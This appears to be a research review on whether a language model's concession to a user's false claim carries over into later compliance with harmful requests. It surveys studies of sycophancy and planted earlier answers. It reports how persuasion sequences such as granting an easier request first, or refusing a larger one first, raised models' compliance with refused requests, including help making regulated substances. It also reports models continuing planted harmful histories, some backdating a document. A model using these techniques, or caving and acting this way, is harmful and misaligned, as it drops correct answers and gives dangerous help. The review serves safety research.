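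Testing at temperature 0 can make the measured rates too low. *PARROT* and Jittham both used this setting, at which a model nearly always gives its single most probable reply. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model would concede in 20% of random samples, its most probable reply is still to hold its answer, so the test records no concession. In ordinary use, where replies vary, one user in five would get the concession.

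A model can also change many of its answers when no one objects to them. In the arithmetic conditions where it was least stable, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about 26% of its answers when Huang and Zhang simply asked for a final answer again. After an objection on those arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any calculation.

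The rates also depend on developers' instructions, which the user may never see. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the rate at which Gemini ignored or misdescribed the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

None of these studies is mainly about obvious falsehoods. They use exam questions, fake reviews, moral stories and disputes at work. The nearest exceptions are *PARROT*'s elementary maths questions and Huang and Zhang's arithmetic. The limited evidence suggests that a strong recent model seldom accepts an obvious falsehood that the user states once. It is much less clear how often the model would accept one after the user insists several times.

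A low rate would also make spontaneous concessions hard to study. If a model conceded a false answer to an easy sum in 1% of conversations, an experimenter would need about 10,000 conversations to collect 100 concessions. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting concessions. But if spontaneous concessions are very rare, their effect can't explain much harmful compliance in ordinary use.

### Whether the model stays with what it conceded

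Suppose the model has just agreed that the sum is 42. Whether the concession lasts could depend on whether the user keeps insisting, drops the subject, or later says that the sum was 43 after all.

The SycEval benchmark tests models with repeated objections that escalate through four levels. Çelebi and colleagues, summarising its results, report that sycophancy persists across turns and put its overall rate near 58%, but most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. A model should keep a corrected answer, so persistence in the pooled results is weak evidence of how firmly models hold on to falsehoods. Each new objection also pushes in the same direction as the last, so a model that keeps agreeing may be responding to the latest objection rather than standing by its earlier concession.

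Ordinary transcripts generally don't show why a model repeats a claim it has conceded. After the concession, both the user's message and the model's reply contain 42, so if the model gives 42 again, it could be deferring to the user or staying consistent with its own reply. The difference matters for carry-over because deference would fit the account in which the model treats the user as an authority, while consistency would fit the accounts in which it continues a pattern or infers its own character.

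*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* separates the two by making the user and the planted reply disagree in half the trials. The model reads a short moral story, followed by a planted verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then states one of the same two verdicts, and the model has to give its verdict again. With two planted verdicts and two user opinions, there are four combinations. Here are invented probabilities that the model's second verdict is "wrong":

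| | User says "wrong" | User says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Planted verdict "wrong" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Planted verdict "acceptable" | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Reading across a row shows what happens when only the user's opinion changes, and reading down a column shows what happens when only the planted verdict changes. Write P(r, u) for the probability of a second verdict of "wrong" after planted verdict r and user opinion u, with W for "wrong" and A for "acceptable". Then

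deference δ = ¼ [P(W,W) − P(W,A) + P(A,W) − P(A,A)]

commitment κ = ¼ [P(W,W) − P(A,W) + P(W,A) − P(A,A)]

In the invented example, deference is ¼ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.30 and commitment is ¼ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10. A model that always repeated the user would have deference 0.5 and commitment 0, and one that always repeated its planted verdict would have the reverse. The two can't add up to more than 0.5, because their sum is half of P(W,W) − P(A,A), so a model with deference close to 0.5 can have at most a small positive commitment.

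Before any chat training, OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a deference of 0.42. Given the limit of 0.5, its commitment was at most 0.08 while the user was stating opinions. So changing the user's opinion moved the model's verdict at least five times as much as changing its own earlier verdict did.

Capitulation, the study's measure of extra reversals under an opposing opinion, equals δ − (κ − κₙ), where κₙ is the model's commitment after the neutral remark. For the same model, capitulation was 0.54. Deference accounted for 0.42, and the remaining 0.12 arose because the model was less committed to its planted verdict when the user stated opinions than when the user made a neutral remark.

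If chat models behave the same way, a concession would last mainly because the user's claim is still in the conversation. But OLMo-3 7B at this stage had only learned to predict text, the user's opinion came after the planted verdict, and most of the questions were moral. Later training changed its capitulation by roughly 0.15 or less, lowering it in the version trained to follow instructions and raising it in the version trained to reason at length. Across 29 lines of models, the typical change between the base model and the released model was 0.11, in either direction.

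The average also doesn't show which questions a model gives way on. In one story, the narrator knowingly puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. With an opposing opinion, the chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its planted verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's chat model, trained from the same Llama base, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Conceding one claim may therefore be evidence of how a particular model handles that claim, but only weak evidence of how easily it gives way in general.

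A planted answer somewhat influences a model even when no one is pressuring it. Huang and Zhang took stories on which a model's samples were split and planted the verdict it gave less often. The model then returned to its more common verdict at only 0.53 of the rate expected if it had ignored the planted one and answered afresh. When the planted verdict came with a paragraph of reasons, it did so at only 0.37–0.40 of the expected rate.

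This result comes closest to showing a concession that lasts after the user drops the subject. When an answer the model would not normally give is presented as its own, the model tends to keep it. But the effect was found on stories where the model's answers were already split, so it may not occur when the model reliably rejects the planted answer.

The concession is also easy to undo. Huang and Zhang used each model's own less common replies as its earlier answers, then had the user confidently state the verdict the model usually gave. In nine of ten models, this raised the rate of returning to the usual verdict by between 32.5 and 76.8 percentage points. A user who said "sorry, it was 43 after all" could presumably get the model to take back its concession about the sum even more easily.

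### Whose position it was

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) directly tested whether a model's response to a position depends on who the position is attributed to. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's position on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma with a note attributing a different position to the model, the user or another AI. They counted a model as adopting the planted position if it now assigned that position a higher probability than the one it had originally preferred.

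| Model | Attributed to the model itself | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In these three older models, a position attributed to the user never had more influence than the same position attributed to the model. In the five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two was much smaller, at most 28 points. GPT-5.4 adopted its own supposed earlier position in only 12% of cases.

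GPT-4o adopted the position 80.6% of the time when the note referred to "your previous answer", but 13.3% of the time when the word "your" was removed. This fits the idea that some models give special weight to what they believe they said themselves, which matters for planted concessions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini responded about the same with or without the word, which suggests that newer models would be harder to influence in this way.

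This doesn't necessarily contradict the planted-verdict results, in which the user's opinion easily outweighed the model's earlier answer. A model could give its own past answer a lot of weight when nobody objects and still drop it when the user does. In Wang and Koch's experiment, each prompt contained only one attributed position, so the model and the user never disagreed. That position competed only with the answer the model would otherwise have given. In the planted-verdict trials, the user spoke last and often contradicted the model's supposed answer.

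Wang and Koch also tested whether adopted positions would survive an argument for the model's original view. Between 26% and 47% survived in seven of the eight models, and 86% survived in Qwen 2.5. For GPT-4o, about 24% survived whether the position was attributed to the model, the user or another AI. They conclude that ownership affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

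That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the comparison could only include positions the model had already adopted, and GPT-4o adopted far fewer of those attributed to another AI. The few it did adopt were probably on dilemmas where its position was easiest to change, which could hide a real effect of ownership. The second stage also used a separate prompt that repeated the note and added the counterargument, so the model did not see the reply in which it had changed its mind.

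These findings all concern questions without a correct answer. Wang and Koch ran a related experiment on 17 factual questions, using an argument to push the model toward a different position. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max did not move toward the false answer at all. A strong model may shift so little on plain facts that there is very little persistence to explain.

### From statements to actions

Concessions would matter much less for safety if a model agreed with a user in words and then acted as though nothing had changed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated views and actions before and after a long interaction. They asked models for their view on a topic and also gave them a task in which the choice of action or software tool implied a view. For example, someone who supports veganism might be expected to book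 a vegan restaurant.

In one version, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. In another, one model used a set technique, such as an appeal to empathy, to persuade the other. Models also read long political texts or researched a political subject on their own.

| Model and interaction | Changed statements | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
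| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 changed its stated view more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often. If the two measures covered the same topics, Claude must have changed its action without changing its stated view in at least 15% of the debates, and a count of verbal concessions alone would have missed those cases.

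Some of the changes in action may be noise. GPT-5 changed 9.9% of its actions and only 1.7% of its stated views after doing its own research, when no one had tried to persuade it. But the changes after debate and persuasion are several times larger, so they are unlikely to be mostly noise.

When Geng and colleagues exposed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to persuasion of different lengths, most of the change in stated views appeared within the first few rounds, while changes in action kept growing. Agreeing in words may have made the models gradually more willing to act, or actions may simply have taken more argument to change. The results can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers varied the number of rounds, not whether the model conceded in the early ones.

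The models in these experiments were also given much more than a bare false assertion. Ten rounds of argument about a dilemma include reasons, some of them possibly good, while a user who just repeats that 17 and 26 make 42 offers none. A more relevant test would be whether a model that conceded the sum then used 42 in a spreadsheet. That seems quite likely if the user asks for the spreadsheet next, because the model and the user have now agreed on 42.

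### Why this does not yet reach harmful requests

Half of the debate and persuasion topics came from a set of safety questions, chosen because one model would answer them and another would refuse. The study by Geng and colleagues therefore comes closer than the others here to measuring whether conversation changes a model's willingness to help with something harmful. But a change in either direction counted, so the totals include models that became more cautious. The models were also retested on the same question they had argued about, which is quite different from losing an argument about arithmetic and then receiving a request about a neighbour's email.

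The other studies have the same limitation in a stronger form, because they return to a question that already has an answer in the transcript. Repeating that answer is the simplest way to continue, whether the model is deferring to the user or standing by its own words. A model could do this without becoming more compliant in general.

With the email request, there is no earlier answer to repeat, so a model could go on saying 42 indefinitely and still refuse.

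## Persuasion experiments: what granting a small request does to the next one

Persuasion experiments come closer to the email example because they end with a new request. In the most relevant experiments, a model first grants a small request, and researchers then test how it responds to one its developer would want it to refuse.

### Seven ways to persuade a model

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven persuasion techniques that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, had described in people. One of these, *commitment*, is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which an easier, related request comes first.

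The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. Every conversation ended with a request for help making a regulated substance. The researchers picked six substances from official US lists, each from a different pharmacological category. They ran a pilot first to find substances that the models would sometimes, but not always, help make.

Each technique had two prompts of similar length, tone and context, one with the technique and one without. Three models, six substances, seven techniques and two prompts per technique make 252 combinations. With 500 conversations for each, the total was 126,000.

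A reply could show no compliance, partial compliance (some of the ingredients, but not key details such as quantities) or full compliance (a substantive procedure with specifics). The compliance rates seem to combine partial and full compliance, since Jordan describes the outcome as "not refused". Jordan also notes that GPT-5 mini, one of the tested models, rated the conversations, including its own. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that human raters checked a sample of 70 and that their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.73.

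| Technique | What the prompt added | Control | With the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has granted an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is a relative | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Many others ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous scientist | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
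| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the techniques, because the size of each technique's effect depended heavily on its wording.

Wording mattered a lot even in the control column, where compliance ranged from 19% to 57% for requests about the same six substances. In the published example for commitment, the control is the request alone. If the other commitment controls also contained only the request, the models complied with a direct request 47% of the time, and four of the techniques had lower rates. For instance, users who praised the model got help 26% of the time.

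A matched control shows that a technique works better than a similar message without it, but not that it works better than simply asking, because the control itself may sometimes lower compliance. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that, for one substance, Claude Haiku 4.5 helped 6% of the time when the request came from a stranger and 66% of the time when it came from the user's sister. The difference may come from the sister raising compliance or the stranger lowering it.

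Commitment doesn't have this problem, because its control appears to be a direct request. Its 36-point increase is therefore the best evidence from this study that an earlier exchange can make a model more compliant. Jordan reports that compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% for GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The averages imply that Haiku already complied about 82% of the time when asked directly, which left little room for an increase, so its smaller gain doesn't mean it was harder to persuade.

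The same group had found much larger effects in a preliminary study of an older model, GPT-4o mini. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven persuasion techniques in 28,000 conversations that asked the model either to insult the user or to help make a regulated drug. Across the seven techniques, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. With commitment, where a smaller request comes first, it reached 100% for both requests. It rose from 18.8% for the insult, when the model was first asked for a milder one, and from 0.7% for the drug, when it was first asked about making a harmless compound.

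In 70,000 conversations that covered other insults and substances, the average increase in compliance fell from 39 to 28 points, although commitment remained the most reliable technique. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the techniques raised compliance only about half the time, partly because the model already complied with some requests, and refused others, almost every time. The increase in the 2026 study was smaller still, at 16 points. Newer models' resistance may not be the only reason, because that study also dropped the insults, which were an easier request.

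### Is it consistency?

Cialdini explains commitment effects by people's desire to be consistent with what they have already said or done. If models behave similarly, conceding a false sum might also make them more likely to comply later. But making an easier request first changes several things at once. It presents the subject as an ordinary one to ask about, the reply adds related information to the transcript, and the exchange sets a pattern of the user asking for a procedure and the assistant supplying it. The control has none of these, so comparing against it can't show which of them matter.

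According to Jordan, the model's compliance with the easier request in the 2026 study was scripted, so a general tendency to please can't explain the increase in later compliance. The increase has to come from something in the transcript. This is a real carry-over effect, but it comes from giving help rather than conceding a falsehood.

Having related information in the conversation doesn't seem to be enough to raise compliance. In the published example of a reciprocity prompt, the user supplies instructions for the easier substance and then asks about the regulated one. Across all the reciprocity conversations, the models complied 24% or 31% of the time, depending on how much trouble the user claimed to have taken. Both rates are below the 47% for a direct request and far below the 83% when the model itself had apparently given the instructions for the easier substance.

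The model's authorship may not explain the difference, because the user's instructions came in the same message as the request, while the model's came in an earlier turn. A user who offers chemistry instructions as a favour may also look suspicious. A cleaner experiment would put identical instructions in an earlier turn and vary only who wrote them.

The 2025 study contains another useful comparison, which its researchers didn't plan. In the control for scarcity, the user first asked whether GPT-4o mini could help with an unspecified task, and it replied "Of course!" (the researchers generated this reply once and reused it in every conversation). The user then made the drug request in the same words as in the control for commitment, where the request was the whole conversation. The model complied 47.9% of the time in the scarcity control, compared with 0.7% in the commitment control.

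Nearly half of the increase attributed to commitment appeared after an exchange about nothing in particular, in which the model promised to help. The same exchange lowered compliance with the insult request from 18.8% to 13.2%, which is hard to explain if the model complied to stay consistent with its promise. In another control with no earlier turn, adding an irrelevant remark and slightly changing the introduction to the drug request raised compliance to 99.9%. GPT-4o mini's refusals were so sensitive to wording that a rise to 100% after a small favour reveals little about why it complied.

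There is separate evidence that models give some extra weight to their own words. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers and found that they changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when told that they had written the argument themselves. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that models' earlier answers influence their answers to other questions even when nobody asks them to be consistent. This happened in all 22 models tested, mostly when they answered as if taking a survey.

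The second finding is closer to carry-over, since the earlier answer affects a different question. But survey answers are statements of opinion, and a model that gives consistent opinions won't necessarily become more likely to help with something harmful. Wang and Koch's finding that GPT-5.4 seldom adopted its own supposed earlier position also suggests that the tendency toward consistency is weak in some newer models.

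The exchange about the sum lacks most of what the commitment prompts contain. It isn't about email accounts, it includes no information that would help someone get into one, and the model hasn't yet helped with anything similar. The model has only given in to the user, and neither study by Meincke and colleagues tests the effect of that alone.

An obvious attempt at persuasion could backfire. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a tactic, "compliance rates plummet", so the researchers had to make some prompts more subtle. The models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. A user who spends several messages insisting that 17 and 26 make 42 also makes the pressure obvious, which supports the idea that pushback itself may make a model more suspicious.

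### When the model refuses first

Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment starts with a refused request instead of a granted one. Cialdini and colleagues named the technique in 1975, after a field experiment in which 50.0% of people who had first refused a larger request agreed to a smaller one, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the smaller request. Jordan's experiment has better controls than the commitment study, and the models wrote their own first replies.

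The experiment used 60 items. In one of them, the small request is for the model's opinion on which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The large request is to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagrees is a fool. Each of nine models received the small request in four conditions:

- as the whole conversation (the direct ask);
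- after a harmless factual question, such as what services advertising agencies offer;
- after the large request from the same item;
- after the large request from an unrelated item.

Each model received every item ten times in each condition. Two judge models from other companies read only the final request and reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both labeled it that way.

To estimate the effect of an earlier turn, Jordan compared each item with itself and then averaged the differences. If p(i, T) is how often a model complied with item i after turn T, and p(i, direct) is how often it complied when asked directly, then

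effect of T = (1/60) × Σ [p(i, T) − p(i, direct)], summed over the 60 items.

If the model answered an item in 3 of 10 direct asks and in 7 of 10 conversations after the large request, that item would contribute +40 percentage points. An item it never answered would contribute zero.

Adding items improves precision more than repeating runs does, because the effect varies a lot from item to item. For Claude Opus 5, going from one run per item to ten would narrow the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 points, while going from 10 items to 60 would narrow it from 19.4 to 8.7. Similarly, the 126,000 conversations about regulated substances covered only six substances, so the results are less certain than the number of conversations suggests.

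| Model | Direct ask | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the matching large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
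| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

(The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate comparison, in which the direct rates differed from those shown by at most 2.1 points.)

The technique worked on four of the five Claude models. Opus 5 gave its opinion 65.8% of the time after the large request, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. The same sequence lowered compliance by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it had started from a similar rate to Opus 5. It also lowered compliance on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, and made no significant difference to the other two models.

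If the same earlier exchange can more than double one model's compliance and nearly eliminate another's, a concession's carry-over effect may also appear in one model and be absent or reversed in the next. A small average effect across models could hide large effects in opposite directions.

Opus 5 often gave part of what the large request asked for, so its result isn't purely an effect of refusing. Both judges counted its first reply as a full refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. It complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal, and at least 97% of the time otherwise. So some of the conversations are close to a foot-in-the-door sequence. But when Jordan keeps only the full refusals and compares each item with itself, compliance still rises by 33.7 points on the 49 remaining items.

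Jordan suggests that models continue the policy stated in their previous reply, and that the result depends on what this policy covers. In this experiment, models mostly refused because they didn't know enough to answer. A model that declines to produce an objective ranking because it would be guessing can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines because a request is harmful, the same reason applies to a smaller version of that request.

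If this is right, the wording of a concession should matter. "You're right, it's 42" concedes only the sum. "You're right, I should have trusted you" expresses trust in the user, and a model that kept trusting the user might also believe their story about the neighbour's email. An experimenter could insert either reply after the same argument and test whether only the second raises compliance.

### The effect of one harmless question

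The most important result for studying concessions is that compliance fell on all nine models after the harmless questions, by an average of 17.8 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. The user hadn't pushed, flattered or asked for anything objectionable, and the model hadn't refused anything.

It isn't clear why this happened. Perhaps a factual answer sets a factual tone, which makes an unsupported opinion look out of place. Earlier turns don't have this effect in general. When Jordan repeated the comparison with refused requests from public test collections, a harmless question made no difference or raised compliance slightly. A harmless exchange greatly raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request.

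Both research teams tested the same version of GPT-5 mini, with opposite results. Helping with an easier substance doubled its compliance with the request about the regulated one, from 32.7% to 65.8%. Answering a harmless factual question cut its compliance with the opinion request from 46.0% to 11.5%. In both cases the model had just been helpful on the same topic. The two substance requests were both for a procedure, though the substances differed in how objectionable they were, whereas the other experiment followed a factual question with a different kind of request, for an unflattering opinion.

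The two experiments differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it counts against the idea that any earlier cooperation makes a model more compliant. The earlier cooperation may need to resemble the next request, and agreeing that 17 and 26 make 42 doesn't resemble helping someone get into an email account.

The choice of control can change the conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 13.8% of the time after the matching large request, which is 16.0 points less than with a direct ask but 13.5 points more than after a harmless question. Jordan calculates that using the harmless question as the control would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

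A test of concessions would face the same problem. Suppose a model complied with the email request at these invented rates:

| Before the email request | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing (direct ask) | 30% |
| The user asks for the sum and accepts 43 | 15% |
| The user disputes 43, and the model holds firm | 8% |
| The user disputes 43, and the model concedes | 16% |

The last two rows show carry-over: after the same argument, the model complies twice as often if it has conceded. Comparing concession only with the direct ask would wrongly suggest that conceding makes the model safer, since compliance falls from 30% to 16%.

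Compliance after a concession is almost the same as after the neutral exchange about the sum, so holding firm has made the model stricter, rather than the concession making it unusually compliant. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) provides some evidence that this can happen. In its two-turn conversations, models that had followed a rule despite pressure in the first turn were more likely to keep following it in the second than models that had followed it without any pressure. This may be partly because a model that resists once probably had a stronger inclination to follow the rule anyway. Planted replies would avoid this selection problem.

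The error can also be an overestimate. For GPT-4o mini, a harmless opening exchange raised compliance with the drug request from 0.7%, when asked directly, to 47.9%. If compliance after a conceded falsehood were 50%, comparing it with the direct request would suggest that the concession added about 49 points, when almost any opening might have had the same effect.

So a good test needs a direct ask, a neutral exchange about sums, and a version in which the model holds firm. The direct ask shows whether a user gains anything by arguing about the sum first, which is what a developer worried about misuse wants to know. The neutral exchange shows how much of any change comes from having talked about sums at all. Jordan's experiment had no condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic, such as the sum.

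### Opinions and usable help

Jordan's 60 items asked only for unflattering opinions. Naming the airline with the worst safety culture could be unfair to the airline, but it wouldn't give anyone the means to do harm.

To see whether the results applied more widely, Jordan also tested six models on requests from ten public collections. The requests were ones the models had sometimes refused but that were not clearly harmful, and most were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. The door-in-the-face sequence did not significantly raise compliance on any model. Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often after the sequence than when asked directly, but this could be chance, as there were only 30 requests, each run once.

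The difference seems to depend on what a reply would give the user. Asking for more first raised compliance by 20.5 points when the user wanted an opinion or explanation, and lowered it by 11.7 points when the user wanted something usable. Other models had labelled these requests without seeing the results. When Jordan had 265 of the requests for something usable rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time without any persuasion.

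The commitment result from Meincke and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they asked for usable help. It shows that an earlier exchange can raise compliance with such requests, at least when the model has just helped with something similar. But they chose substances that the models sometimes helped with already. Jordan repeated refused requests to six models, including the three that Meincke and colleagues tested, and found that most of the refusals weren't borderline. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the requests got both refusals and answers in four more attempts.

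In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received 75 requests for usable help that it had refused consistently. It complied 2.3% of the time when asked directly, and making a larger request first changed that rate by less than one percentage point. A study of concessions that used only requests like these could easily miss an increase in compliance with borderline ones, so it would need to include both kinds and report them separately. Whether the email request is borderline would depend on the model and on what the user said about the neighbour.

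## What earlier harmful acts in a conversation do to later ones

Doing something harmful is a far closer precedent for the email request than agreeing that 17 and 26 make 42. If even earlier harmful acts barely affect the model's next choice, conceding a false sum probably won't affect it much either.

### Three planted harmful steps

*History Anchors* tested this with 100 short situations from ten fields, including finance, healthcare and academic integrity. In one of them, the model reads that it asked for leaked exam material in a private chat, paid for it knowing this broke the rules, and used it to plan its revision. A classmate then asks whether it will keep using the material. The model must pick one of four next steps: tell the instructor and stop, seal the material and ask the integrity office to decide, quietly keep using it, or share answers with allies. Every situation offers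 two safe steps and two unsafe ones, and one of the unsafe steps is worse than carrying on as before.

Each of the 17 models went through every situation twice. The first time, a neutral instruction told the model that it was a decision-making agent and should choose one action. The second time, the instruction added that its behaviour "MUST stay consistent with the strategy shown in the prior history". These are the results for ten of the models after three harmful steps:

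| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral instruction | Unsafe choices, told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

The strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models switched to a safe step every time under the neutral instruction. When the extra sentence told them to stay consistent, they chose an unsafe step 91% to 98% of the time and often went further than the history required. In one situation, a student had been discarding inconvenient survey responses. Sixteen of the 17 models handed over the raw data under the neutral instruction. When told to stay consistent, 13 made an unsafe choice, and nine of those chose to backdate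 a document so that the exclusions would look planned.

Perhaps these models have a strong tendency to continue a pattern, which their safety training normally suppresses. A simpler explanation is that they were following an instruction. After three harmful steps, an instruction to keep to the same strategy is an instruction to do harm, and the history only specifies which harm. The weak effect on small models such as GPT-5.4 nano fits both explanations, since small models may be worse at continuing patterns and at following instructions.

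Someone arguing about a sum usually gives no such order, so the results under the neutral instruction are the better guide to whether conceding a falsehood makes a model more compliant afterward. Under that instruction, a record of earlier harmful acts had no visible effect on the strongest models. A user could say "you agreed with me a moment ago, so be consistent", but nobody has shown that this would work as well as a sentence in the developer's instructions.

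The extra sentence had almost no effect after three safe steps. Sixteen models chose unsafely at most 7% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 8%. The number of harmful steps needed to change this varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 4% to 100% when one of the three steps was harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one harmful step and 98% with two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one and reached 76% with two.

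These thresholds are approximate. This second run should have matched the main one at three harmful steps, but Opus 4.7 chose unsafely about 70% of the time instead of 91%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 5% of the time instead of 22%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often continued the harmful course without any demand for consistency, but part of this came from the order of the options. Reordering them lowered Gemini's rate from 76% to 47% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 42%. A model choosing at random would score 50%, since half of the options are unsafe. (The order made much less difference to the rates under the consistency instruction, which changed by at most 7 points in the five models tested.)

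The experiment never combined an all-safe history with the neutral instruction, so it can't show how often Gemini would have chosen unsafely without the harmful record, or whether that record caused the unsafe choices that remain.

The setup may also understate how much a model's own earlier acts influence its later ones. The harmful steps appeared as a list in the user's message rather than as the model's earlier turns, and some older models give a position much more weight when they treat it as their own. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, and reasoning could have changed the results in either direction.

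*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* provides some evidence about violations that models committed themselves. When the model Kimi had broken a rule without pressure, it returned to the rule after a neutral follow-up 62% of the time. When it had broken the rule after an employee complained about costs, it returned only 20% of the time.

The character account predicts the opposite, because it holds that pressure helps excuse the violation and makes it less revealing. However, the complaint about costs was still in the transcript at the second turn, and it was as good an argument as before. Much less of this kind of pressure remains when a user has stopped talking about sums and moved on to the email account.

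### Milgram's experiment with language models

In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) recounts that 26 of the 40 people in the first experiment continued to the end. Each shock was only slightly worse than the last, so someone who had given ten had no obvious reason to stop at the eleventh.

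In 2026, researchers put 11 open models in the participant's place and scripted the other roles. The model had 12 shock buttons to work through. When it refused, the experimenter insisted, and refusing ended the trial only if the model refused again after five such prompts. They ran 30 trials per model in each of eight conditions, or 2,640 in total.

Of the 11 models, all but Kimi K2.5 pressed the last button in at least one trial. MiniMax M2.5 did so once in 240 trials, while Gemma 3n and LFM2 24B did so in nearly every trial under almost all conditions. Across all models and conditions, about 30% of trials ended with the final shock. In Milgram's study, 65% of participants gave the final shock, but the procedures differ too much for a fair comparison.

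These results show that many open models will go along with gradual escalation, but not that the gradualness causes them to. No trial began at the last button, so nobody knows how many models would have pressed it immediately. The researchers suggest hiding the model's past actions from it as a next step, which would help show whether those actions affect what it does later.

In half of the conditions, the software pressed every odd-numbered button and recorded each press as the model's own reply. Models first objected at button 9.05 on average in these conditions, compared with 7.50 when they made every decision themselves. The researchers attributed one button of this delay to the decisions the models didn't get to make and the rest to the planted presses.

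But taking away half of a model's decisions can delay its first objection by more than that, even if the planted presses have no influence on it. For example, if a model had a 10% chance of objecting at every button it decided on, whatever came before, it would first object at button 7.5 on average if it decided on all 12, and at button 9.9 if it decided only on the even-numbered ones (counting a trial without objections as 13, as the researchers did). Real models probably object more as the shocks get worse, which would shorten the delay, but the researchers' result is still weak evidence that planted harmful acts made the models more obedient.

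Keeping the models' comments in the transcript seems to have mattered more. When the transcript included whatever a model had written alongside each decision, 25% of trials reached the final shock, compared with 36% when it included only the decisions. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, but a model that can reread its own doubts might plausibly be more likely to stop. A concession such as "I still get 43, but let's use 42" might therefore have less effect on later replies than a plain "you're right".

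The software caused some of the obedience. The two gpt-oss models, open models from OpenAI, often replied in the wrong format, apparently because they were refusing. The software discarded these replies and prompted the models again, so a model that had tried to refuse could end up pressing the button.

### Jailbreaks that escalate

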